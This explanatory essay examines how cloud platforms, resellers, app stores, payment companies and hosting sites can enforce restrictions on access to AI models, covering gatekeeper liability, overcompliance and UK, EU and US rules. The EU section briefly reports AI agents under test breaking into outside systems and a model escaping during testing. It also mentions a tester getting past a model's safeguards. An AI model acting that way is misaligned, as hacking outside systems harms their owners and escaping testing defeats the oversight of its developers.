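# Platforms and cloud providers as enforcement points for restricting access to AI models

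## The companies between an AI model and its users

Most people who use a powerful AI model never hold a copy of it. They send text over the internet to a model running in a data centre and get an answer back. Several companies can stand between the developer and the user, such as a cloud provider that runs the servers, a reseller, an app store or a company that processes the payment. These companies are called intermediaries, and each can refuse service. Governments and AI developers increasingly use them to keep particular people, companies or countries from using particular models. An intermediary that does this, whether under a legal order or by choice, becomes an enforcement point.

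The pressure to restrict access comes largely from what recent models can do to computer systems. According to *Project Glasswing*, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in critical infrastructure. The document announces Anthropic's programme to give selected defenders early access to the model. Knowledge of such flaws helps both people repairing the software and people trying to break into it. In June 2026 Anthropic began selling one model in two forms. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told its customers that Claude Fable 5 was on general sale with safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model without them, was available only to a small group.

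It is harder to establish how much danger any one model adds. When a tester got past some of Fable 5's safeguards that month, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws the tester had found were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, restricting Fable 5 alone would have done little to limit what an attacker could do.

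### One request to a hosted model

A hosted model stays on a company's servers, so the company can withdraw access to it. For example, a programmer might install a coding app on a phone, pay for it by card each month and ask it to look for flaws in some software. The app's maker buys access to the model from a reseller, which forwards the request to a cloud platform that runs the model under contract with the model's developer. Real chains are often shorter (someone who uses a developer's own website deals with the developer directly), but this one includes every kind of company.

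The app store and the payment company are involved before the programmer sends a request. The store knows the programmer's account and device, and it can remove the app, though a web version would still be available. The payment company knows who paid whom, how much and when, and it can decline the payment or drop the app's maker as a client. Neither can distinguish a request for an exploit from a harmless one.

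A reseller handles the request itself. OpenRouter, which sells many developers' models, stores metadata on each request, such as its length and how long the answer took. It keeps the text only when the customer opts in, when the text may contain child sexual abuse material, or when the customer uses an endpoint that requires retention to prevent abuse. A reseller can close a customer's account or drop a model from its catalogue. It can also hide its customers from companies further up the chain, which may know only the reseller's account.

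A cloud platform's view of requests depends on the contract as much as on the technology. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for selling models, runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A developer that sells through Bedrock therefore cannot see customers' requests. Fable 5 was briefly an exception. In June, customers who wanted the model had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it needed the data to study jailbreaks, the techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

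AWS has since stopped passing the data on. According to its *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its two successors itself for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. Customers who forbid retention get an error message instead of an answer, unless they qualify for an exemption. Claude models released before Fable 5 have no such condition. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and Google has described a similar practice on its own cloud. The same platform may thus hold a full month of one customer's requests and none of another's, depending on which models they chose. AWS can suspend a customer from a single model or from all of Bedrock, either for breaking its terms or for not answering its questions.

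A developer knows the most about its users when it sells to them directly. It can see the account, the payment and the volume of use, and it can read the requests. OpenAI, for example, lets a limited number of staff and contractors read them when investigating abuse. A developer can also ask for documents. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the company may ban an account opened from an unsupported location. Such a check identifies the person behind the account but reveals much less about whom that person works for, which restrictions often depend on. Besides closing accounts, a developer can block one kind of request for everybody or retire the model.

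One company can hold several of these positions. Google develops models, sells them through its own cloud and runs an app store. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and is also a major investor in Anthropic.

### A downloaded model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Users usually download the file from a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face. The site can log the download and the account or network address behind it, and it can delete the file or require approval before releasing it. It can't control copies that users have already downloaded, which they can pass to one another. The developer can't see the requests users send to their copies or shut those copies down, and classifiers on the developer's servers don't screen those requests.

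If the user owns the chips, no company stands between the user and the model. If the user rents them, the only company in between is the provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing power on which customers run software they choose. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), such a provider can probably use billing details and basic technical data on hardware use to tell whether a large job is training a model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computation the job consumed. It cannot check the details of the job, such as the data that went into it, without looking directly at the customer's code or data. These findings concern very large jobs. A person who rents one machine to run a downloaded model would hardly stand out among ordinary customers.

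The companies on the two routes compare as follows.

| Company | Identity | Payment and volume | Content of requests | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer selling directly | Account details, sometimes photo ID | Both | Yes, under its own access rules | An account, a kind of request, the whole model |
| Cloud platform selling the model | Customer's cloud account | Both | Passes through; kept for some models | A customer's access, or the model on that platform |
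| Reseller | Account details | Both | Passes through; mostly not stored | An account, or a model in its catalogue |
| App store | Store account and device | Purchases through the store | No | The app |
| Payment company | Payer and payee | Amounts, but not requests | No | A payment, or the seller's account |
| Model-hosting site | Account or network address | Downloads only | No | The file on that site |
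| IaaS provider | Customer's cloud account | Both, as computing time | Only by inspecting code or data | The customer's account or machines |

### Sanctions lists, export licences and is-informed letters

A sanctions list names people and organisations with whom business is prohibited. The main US list comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals And Blocked Persons List (SDN) Human Readable Lists* describes it as covering individuals and companies that targeted countries own or control, others who act for those countries, and groups such as terrorists and drug traffickers regardless of country. Americans and American companies must freeze the assets of anyone on the list and generally may not deal with them. Because the ban applies to people rather than products, it can cover a chatbot subscription as well as a bank loan. Sanctions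 screening is the routine checking of customers and transactions against such lists.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular thing to a particular place, person or use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers controls on "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS (2024) explained in guidance to industry that whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its end use and its end user. BIS also publishes lists, such as the Entity List, each with its own restrictions on dealing with the parties it names. An exporter may therefore be free to sell a buyer office software but need a licence to sell the same buyer an advanced chip.

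Export law is hard to apply to hosted models. Its "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but when someone uses a hosted model, the weights never leave the developer's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered it far from clear that such remote use counts as an export, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. The government has since regulated remote access to rented chips through an interim rule that BIS (2026) released in November. Open weights raise a separate difficulty because the export regulations make an exception for widely disseminated software. The Harvard Law Review discussed this exception as a possible defence for Anthropic, but it seems to fit open weights better,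 since anyone can download them.

An is-informed letter is a private letter from BIS telling one company that it needs a licence for stated exports or activities. Each letter sets out what it covers, how BIS will judge licence applications and how to submit them. A recipient that goes ahead without a licence breaks the law just as it would under a published rule, and faces administrative or criminal penalties. The letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor that has not received one may go on selling. Such letters appeal to the government because they can impose the requirement at once, without a published draft and a comment period. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, before that October's public rule on sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) treats the order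 of 12 June 2026, which barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as part of this practice but calls its breadth unprecedented.

### Why governments work through intermediaries

A person who misuses a model may be anonymous or live in a country that will not extradite them, whereas a cloud company has a known address, assets that a court can seize and a business it wants to keep. The company also already has the records and the ability to cut off access. Governments have long relied on companies to enforce rules in other industries. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks, which must identify their customers and act against money laundering.

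Only a few companies can supply computing power on the scale that the most advanced models need, far fewer than there are banks, and each of them serves several AI developers. A regulator can reach many developers by supervising those few companies, and can leave small customers alone by looking only at the largest users. It also gets information that doesn't come from the developers themselves. Much of what governments know about advanced AI development comes from developers' own reports, and Heim and colleagues argue that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. They concede that unless many countries adopt similar duties, customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

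Heim and colleagues propose four roles for "compute providers", the companies that supply computing power for AI. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft, for example with guards, firewalls and strict control over access to the machines. Heim and colleagues judged existing defences adequate against opportunistic thieves but inadequate against skilled, persistent ones. As a record keeper, a provider keeps basic facts about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a harmful system to its maker after an incident. Providers already collect most of this information for billing.

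The remaining two roles require more of the provider. A verifier checks what customers declare. For example, if developers must report any training run above a certain size and a customer states that it trained only a few small models, the provider compares that statement with the customer's actual chip use and flags any mismatch. An enforcer acts on violations, for instance by withholding computing power from a developer until it proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. Heim and colleagues want these two roles kept separate because a provider may have to cut off a customer based on police intelligence, without having verified anything itself, and a mismatch that it does find may call only for a report to the regulator. The 2023 executive order that they used as their case study, and that provided much of the legal basis for their proposal, was revoked in January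 2025 after the change of administration, but the four roles do not depend on it.

The proposal by Heim and colleagues covers companies that rent out computing power for customers to use as they choose. It leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, such as Bedrock, which sells access to Claude, although Heim and colleagues say the same roles could help if governments wished to regulate those services too. In 2024 they found that a provider of rented chips could easily close an account but could not single out one model without inspecting the customer's code or data. A platform that runs the model itself can tell which model each customer is calling, so it can block one model and leave the others available. On 12 June, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all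 users in all regions, and every other Anthropic model on the platform stayed available.

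## Choosing the company that will enforce and defining its duty

A government that wants to keep certain people from using an AI model can usually choose among several intermediaries to enforce the restriction. It has to decide which of them will refuse service before it defines the duty, because a company can act only on the information it has and withhold only the services it provides.

### Kraakman's four conditions

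The standard account of when the law should make one company answer for another's wrongdoing comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who wrote in 1986 mainly about the lawyers and accountants of dishonest companies. He called them gatekeepers. They provide some support that the wrongdoer needs, and the law penalises them if they fail to withhold it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for such a rule:

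1. "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter";
2. "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives";
3. gatekeepers "who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever "the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers";
4. "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower and more awkward.

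Kraakman's condition about penalties is met when the government can't effectively punish the wrongdoer directly. This is often the case with small foreign companies. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from the UK communications regulator Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, reported 31 fines against 11 online services, totalling more than £7 million. Two of the services had paid, a total of £135,000. Most of the services Ofcom pursued early on were small and based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay. The condition is therefore easy to meet for an anonymous user or an offshore app maker, and much harder to meet for a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which has assets and an address in the United States.

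Private incentives vary more. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group before any government told it to, so a law requiring only that would have added little. A reseller that earns a commission on each request loses money whenever it refuses one. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that the usual economic case for shielding online platforms from liability leaves out both this financial interest in tolerating bad actors and how cheaply platforms can now automate monitoring. They find that economics does not justify a broad shield once both are included.

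*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) accepts gatekeeper liability only where adding it to wrongdoers' own liability deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and says this is difficult if not impossible to show. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) argues that Kraakman's framework treats the people a gatekeeper screens as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights to free expression, privacy and association. This criticism applies with some force to AI models, because nearly everyone a cloud company checks is a lawful customer.

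### Comparing the candidates

An official can use four practical tests to check Kraakman's conditions on reliability and cost. The first is visibility, or whether the company can see the fact the rule depends on, such as a customer's nationality or the kind of request. The second is precision, or whether the company can refuse the excluded customer or use without refusing others. The third is market concentration, which determines how many companies the government must supervise. The fourth is how easily an excluded user can go elsewhere.

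| Company | Visibility | Precision of blocking | Market concentration | Ease of going elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model platform | Good: the account, the model called and, for some models, the requests | Good: one customer or one model | High: a few hyperscalers, though resellers add many more sellers | Easy if another cloud sells the same model without the duty |
| IaaS provider | Poor, except for very large jobs | Poor: the account or the machines, not a particular model | High for the largest jobs, low for small ones | Easy for small jobs, hard for very large ones |
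| App store | The app and the store account, but no requests | One app in one country, for all its users alike | Very high: Apple and Google in most countries | Easy where the app has a web version |
| Model-hosting site | The file and who downloads it, but not its later use | Good for the file, none for copies | One leading site, but anyone can host a file | Very easy once copies circulate |
| Payment company | Payer, payee and amount | Poor: usually the seller's whole business | High among card networks, lower among processors | Easy if the service is free or takes other payment |

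Having few providers helps the government but makes mistakes more harmful, because a customer whom Apple or a hyperscaler wrongly refuses has few other places to go. Another difficulty is that some cloud companies also develop models. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by labelling its computing as internal use, so the duty has to cover computing that a company supplies to itself.

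Judges also consider how far a company is from the misconduct. *Monopolistic Gatekeepers’ Vicarious Liability* (2010) describes a US case in which the court declined, over a dissent, to hold credit card companies liable for infringing material sold by websites whose payments they processed. The article argues that when a gatekeeper cannot deter wrongdoing at acceptable cost, courts should weigh the cost of policing against the misconduct it would prevent.

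### Three cases

Suppose a government wants only vetted defenders to use a hosted model with strong hacking skills, and three clouds sell it. An order to one cloud accomplishes little, because its customers can open an account with another and change a few lines of code. An order to the developer reaches all three, as it did in June when Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access everywhere. But the developer can't easily single out individual buyers on another company's cloud, so it makes sense to split the duty. The developer would supply the model only to clouds that vet customers, and every cloud would vet them under the same rule from the same date. The rule would also have to bar resellers from carrying the model or require them to vet customers.

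Even that arrangement fails Kraakman's reliability condition if excluded users can get the same help from a rival model. Anthropic said rival models could provide the same help in the case of the flaws found with Fable 5 in June. A government therefore has to compare models before it chooses companies, and a restriction on one model is most useful while that model is well ahead of the others.

With an open-weight model, timing matters more than the choice of intermediary. Before release, the developer can decide not to publish, or a hosting site can require approval for each download. Once copies circulate, neither the developer nor the site can recall them, and a provider of rented chips cannot easily look for them. Zittrain described the same loss of control in file sharing, where newer programs did not need the central websites that courts had been able to shut down. He predicted that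 pressure would shift to software authors, and that regulators might ask them to build in a way to recall or alter programs already on users' machines. Some proposals for open-weight models would similarly ask developers to make dangerous abilities hard to restore. For a model already published abroad, none of the five companies in the table meets the reliability condition, and a government can at most get a hosting site to make casual downloading less convenient.

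When a consumer app comes from a foreign developer, the government cannot reach the developer but can reach the domestic intermediaries. There are few app stores, and they can remove a single app in a single country, which is why the 2024 US law on TikTok put duties on them and on hosting companies. A store would have to remove the app for everybody, so this measure works well for keeping the whole public off the app but is poorly suited to excluding only some users, such as civil servants. Blocking the web version requires a further measure, such as an order to internet providers, and cutting off payments affects only paying users.

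### What a company must do, and what counts as failing

Kraakman, as summarised by Zittrain, distinguished three roles for gatekeepers. A bouncer turns away parties that fail a simple test, a chaperone monitors a client throughout a long relationship, and a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. For AI models, enforcing a list of excluded names requires a bouncer. Enforcing a rule against helping with cyberattacks requires a chaperone, because the same account may send harmless requests for months before it sends a harmful one. App stores and payment companies can act only as bouncers, while a cloud platform could take any of the roles, with some loss of privacy.

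The rule must also define what counts as a failure to comply. A company that can't be sure who its customers are will sometimes serve an excluded one, and the legal consequences of that mistake largely determine how it treats its other customers.

A small calculation shows why. Let *m* be the margin that a company earns on a customer in a year, *p* the probability that the customer is one the rule excludes, and *F* the penalty for serving such a customer. If the company always pays when it gets this wrong, serving the customer is worth *m* − *pF*. The company does better to refuse when

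*p* > *m* / *F*.

With a margin of $200 per customer and a penalty of $1 million, a company loses money on average by serving customers whose chance of being excluded is above 1 in 5,000. If a surname, an address or a payment method marks out a group in which one customer in 3,000 is excluded, the company turns away the whole group, including the 2,999 lawful customers in every 3,000.

A planner who weighed everyone's interests would refuse fewer customers than the company does. Suppose an excluded customer does $1 million of harm, the same amount as the penalty, and a lawful customer gains $800 a year from the model beyond the price. Refusing a lawful customer then destroys $1,000 of value, including the company's $200 margin. The planner would refuse only customers whose odds of being excluded were worse than about 1 in 1,000. The company refuses at 1 in 5,000 because it bears the whole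 penalty for serving an excluded customer but only a fifth of the loss from refusing a lawful one. It therefore refuses customers between those two thresholds who should have been served. This is overcompliance, and it occurs here even though the penalty equals the harm.

The result depends on the government catching violations. If it finds only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $100,000 and the company's threshold for refusing a customer rises to 1 in 500, so it serves some customers whom the planner would refuse. With these figures, overcompliance begins once the expected penalty exceeds a fifth of the harm. A company that earns $2 million from a corporate client does better to serve it and pay the fine, even if the client is certain to be excluded. A flat fine therefore leads companies to refuse small customers, such as students, and keep very large ones. US sanctions law partly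 corrects this by letting fines rise to twice the value of the transaction.

Manual review can keep a company from turning away lawful customers, if the margin covers the cost of the review. For a customer with a $200 margin, a $50 review that settled whether they were lawful would be worth paying for. A $300 review would not, so the company would refuse the customer without one.

The liability standards in use differ mainly in how often a mistake leads to a penalty. The following table is based on the same $200 customer, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being excluded, and the same $1 million penalty. The chances of proof and the cost of a check are invented for illustration.

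| Standard | The company pays if it | Expected cost | Left of the $200 | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | serves an excluded customer | $1,000 | −$800 | Refuse |
| Knowledge | knew, which prosecutors can prove 2% of the time | $20 | $180 | Serve, and avoid finding out more |
| Reason to know | missed warning signs, which prosecutors can prove 30% of the time | $300 | −$100 | Refuse, or review where that is cheap |
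| Safe harbour | skipped the required checks, which cost $20 | $20 | $180 | Check, then serve |
| Notice and removal | ignored a notice | Nothing before a notice | $200 | Serve, then remove on notice |
| Court order | disobeyed an order | Nothing before an order | $200 | Serve until ordered |

Strict liability gives the most protection per customer and produces the most wrongful refusals. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued in 2002 that applying it to online gatekeepers would deter too much lawful activity. US sanctions law nonetheless comes close to strict liability, because OFAC can fine a company that did not know its customer was on a sanctions list. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), argues more generally that the threat of liability makes companies less willing to host other people's material.

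Making a company liable only for what it knew has the opposite weakness, because each inquiry into a customer increases its risk of liability. Two early internet cases show how this can discourage care. In 1991 a US court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and found it not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had no reason to know of the contents. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened postings to keep the service suitable for families. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996 with Section 230, which protects US platforms from liability for most of what users post. A cloud company that reads flagged requests would likewise increase its risk of liability under any rule that treated it as knowing what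 its reviewers saw.

A "reason to know" standard judges a company by what a careful company would have noticed, so it doesn't benefit from staying ignorant. The US export regulations use a version of this standard. They count awareness that a fact is highly probable as knowledge, and officials may infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. The standard is clearer if the regulator publishes a list of warning signs that the company can check for. Without one, the company has to guess what an official will find obvious after an incident, and it will tend to guess cautiously.

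A safe harbour sets out steps in advance and protects a company that has taken them. ICLE, a law-and-economics think tank, proposes this approach for Section 230. Platforms would keep their protection for other people's illegal conduct if they took reasonable steps to curb it. Of the standards that require a company to look for excluded customers, a safe harbour is the best for lawful customers, because the company's cost per customer is small and predictable. But the steps are hard to set. A cloud company could satisfy a list of checks that excluded buyers had learned to pass, and it would have no reason to do more. The Harvard Law School Forum article found the same problem with a proposed immunity for corporate gatekeepers. Granting the immunity could weaken existing deterrence, but without it the proposal might only add a burden.

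Under notice and removal, a company is safe from liability until somebody reports a particular customer or item, and it must then act. Because the report raises the company's estimate of *p* far above its threshold, the company will usually remove the customer or item before investigating, even if the report is false. The method also needs something to remove. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) considered how a court might apply it to copyright and generative AI, in place of the existing US procedure for hosted files, which almost certainly doesn't cover generative AI services. A copyright owner would have to demand that the service stop producing anything substantially similar to the work. Filtering outputs would only partly achieve this, and the article finds no simple equivalent of takedown for a model. Restricted capabilities raise the same problem. A notice can identify an account,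 an app listing or a hosted file, but a notice to "stop this model writing exploits" leaves the company to work out how.

### Passing the duty down the chain

The company that the law binds often has no dealings with the final user, so it passes the duty along. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on how regulators enlist private firms, explains that companies do this by reserving in their contracts a right to inspect third parties, and by pressuring or punishing those they catch. For a model that reaches an app's users through a cloud and a reseller, the duty can travel by four means:

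- Contract terms forbid each buyer to supply excluded people and let the seller suspend the account. The buyer must put the same terms into its own contracts.
- In a certification, the customer states in writing who owns it, where it operates and what it will do with the model. A false statement gives the government someone else to prosecute and helps the seller show that it asked.
- A reseller agreement assigns the work: who checks the end customer, how long to keep the records, and how quickly the reseller must cut someone off when told to.
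- Reporting carries information back up, from the reseller to the cloud and from the cloud to the regulator.

Each of these can fail. The cloud provider has no contract with the reseller's customers, so it can punish the reseller but can't demand documents from the person using the model. A certificate doesn't stop customers who are willing to lie. Reporting fails when it would lose the reseller a good customer.

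Penalties also deter small companies less, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a customer brings a margin of $5,000 and has a 5% chance of being excluded. A cloud facing a $1 million penalty expects to lose $50,000, so it refuses the customer. A reseller facing the same penalty with $50,000 of assets expects to lose at most $2,500, so it accepts. Excluded customers will therefore tend to buy from small resellers, particularly those abroad. A cloud can counter this by requiring a deposit from resellers, or by limiting the most restricted models to resellers large enough to pay the penalty.

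Wrongful refusals can also add up along the chain. If a cloud, a reseller and an app maker each independently refuse 5% of lawful users, about 14% lose access. Fewer lose access if all three use the same screening software and flag the same people, but those people then have no other provider to try. The public rule binds only the first company, and the others follow private contracts that regulators may never have read. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that bad design would give enforcing companies broad, unaccountable authority.

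A licence attached to an open-weight model is the weakest kind of flow-down, since it binds people the developer never meets. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face has relied on licences that limit how people may use the models it hosts. The site would like to act only on obvious breaches and leave questions of legality to others. But the licence conditions are often uncertain, and breaches happen on users' own machines, where the site can't check them. In Europe, a hosting site's liability depends on specific knowledge, which it may get from its own detection systems or from a notice. A general suspicion that people misuse a model isn't enough.

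### The UK's orders against supporting services

UK law includes an enforcement duty that begins only when a court imposes it. Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask a court to order other companies to stop supporting an online service that breaks the Act. These companies provide what the Act calls "ancillary services", such as payment services, search engines, sites that make a service's content available, and advertising technology. The Act mainly regulates search engines and services on which users share content, so it covers AI models only when they are part of such a service. The same procedure could be used for other restrictions.

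Ofcom must show that the service has broken an enforceable requirement and is still breaking it. It must also show that the service has ignored Ofcom's decision, has failed to pay a penalty, would probably ignore a decision, or poses a risk too urgent for the usual steps. The application names each company that Ofcom wants the order to bind and gives evidence that the company supports the service. The judge must find the order appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. The judge must also consider the rights of the service, the supporting companies and UK users, which partly answers Laidlaw's complaint.

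Every service restriction order under the *Online Safety Act 2023* must give a date for compliance and an expiry date or period. It can require a company to end a contract, and it should affect only UK users as far as possible. Section 145 allows interim orders. If withdrawing support would not prevent significant harm, section 146 allows the court to order internet providers or app stores to block access.

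This is the simplest duty for the supporting company because the court has already decided whom to refuse. The company has no probability to estimate and no reason to refuse anyone else. However, the procedure is slow and gives nobody an incentive to look for violations.

These powers have been in force since January 2024, and one case has tested their limits. Ofcom investigated an online suicide forum, reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK, whose provider is in the United States. In May 2026 it found the provider in breach, fined it £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to seek a court order. The forum then closed a gap that had let registered UK users log in. According to Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026), this ended the case for an order, because the law requires a continuing breach. Ofcom could not seek an order over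 the unpaid fine alone, and the Act did not allow an order that would take effect if the forum reopened to UK users. The warning seems to have helped, though people can still get in using a VPN, software that hides a user's location.

Griffiths has since suggested several changes, including allowing orders without a continuing breach, allowing orders over unpaid fines, lowering the threshold for interim orders, and extending orders to copies of a blocked site without a new hearing. The powers have come closest to being used on AI in Ofcom's investigation of X over the image-editing features of the chatbot Grok. In January, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Ofcom had not ruled out asking a court to block X but considered the bar high.

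### The EU's power to have a model withdrawn

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the developer, which it calls the provider. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal prevents further supply, and a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during those talks to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

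Acting against the provider is efficient for a hosted model, since the provider can instruct every cloud that sells it, whereas the UK procedure would need evidence about each supporting company. The EU power is also quicker to use, because no court has to approve a request in advance. The power is much weaker against open weights, which no provider can recall once users have downloaded them. A provider with no business in Europe could also ignore both the request and the fine, and the Commission would then have the same trouble collecting fines that Ofcom has had.

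The European Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. It says it prefers to begin with informal compliance talks and will use formal powers where those are not enough. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

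The next month, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and lawyers dispute the Act's reach. By early December, reports described requests for information and this investigation, but no order to withdraw a model.

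## Checking who a customer is and screening names against sanctions lists

A company that must refuse some customers has to know who its customers are. Banks have long had to identify theirs under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed KYC rules for companies that rent out computing power. The rules never took effect, but they describe most of the procedure in detail, and a company selling access to a hosted model could follow nearly all of it.

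### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

Two executive orders led to the proposal that BIS published as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The first, from January 2021, responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and then moved quickly to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were, so investigators had trouble getting names. The second, from October 2023, added the concern that foreign hackers would rent computing power to train AI models that could help with attacks.

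The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, including free trials, but apparently not companies that only sell answers from a ready-made model. The procedure below follows the rule text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from the AGORA database of AI policy documents, except for steps 4 and 5, which companies need in order to comply with sanctions law.

1. Collect the customer's details. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would obtain a name, an address, the places from which the customer would use the service, the means of payment, an email address and a telephone number. It would also log the internet (IP) addresses from which the customer connected.
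2. Verify them. The provider would check documents, use another method, such as comparing the details with a commercial database, or do both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.
3. Find the owners. If the customer was a company, the provider would identify and verify everyone who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it.
4. Compare all these names with the sanctions and export lists.
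5. Have a person review each possible match.
6. Accept or refuse. Each provider would decide in advance when to turn a customer away, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when to close an account it could not verify. It would also set out any redress for these customers.
7. Check again. Customers would report new owners, and the provider would verify its information periodically. It would keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

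BIS proposed requiring fairly little information. It left out national identity numbers because public comments had persuaded it that checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary. Only foreign customers would need verification, but a provider can't know who is foreign until it asks, so it would have had to collect details from everyone. BIS asked the public whether these details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. They probably would be for honest customers, but a hacker who had an American address and a stolen American card and connected through an American server would look domestic. The provider would have had to do only "reasonable due diligence" on the customer's claim to be American.

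Under the proposal, an American provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme, while an American reseller could adopt its supplier's. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, providers would have had to certify their compliance to BIS every year and could have faced civil and criminal penalties. A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identification duty by running an anti-abuse programme that Commerce judged good enough.

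The proposal would also have let Commerce take "special measures" to bar or limit accounts for particular foreign persons or for people in a particular country. Commerce would first have had to investigate and find a pattern of malicious use.

A provider would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The duty depended on the provider's "knowledge". Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this included wilful blindness, as it does under the export regulations. Commerce was to publish the technical thresholds later. Heim and colleagues found that billing and hardware data would probably reveal a very large training job, so a provider could have met much of this duty without reading customers' code. It would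 have had far more trouble telling which large models could help hackers, and Morrison Foerster warned that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model.

BIS estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 core providers, with an upper bound of almost 2,000 firms, including resellers that might never have checked a customer's identity. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told BIS that it had "grave concerns" about the effect on these companies and on the privacy of internet users worldwide. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. Some commenters on an earlier version of the rule made the same prediction because competent hackers know how to get past identity checks.

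The proposal now appears to be dormant. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further steps. The revocation of the October 2023 order removed the basis for the duties on resellers and AI training, but the January 2021 order, issued by the first Trump administration, still calls for identity checks.

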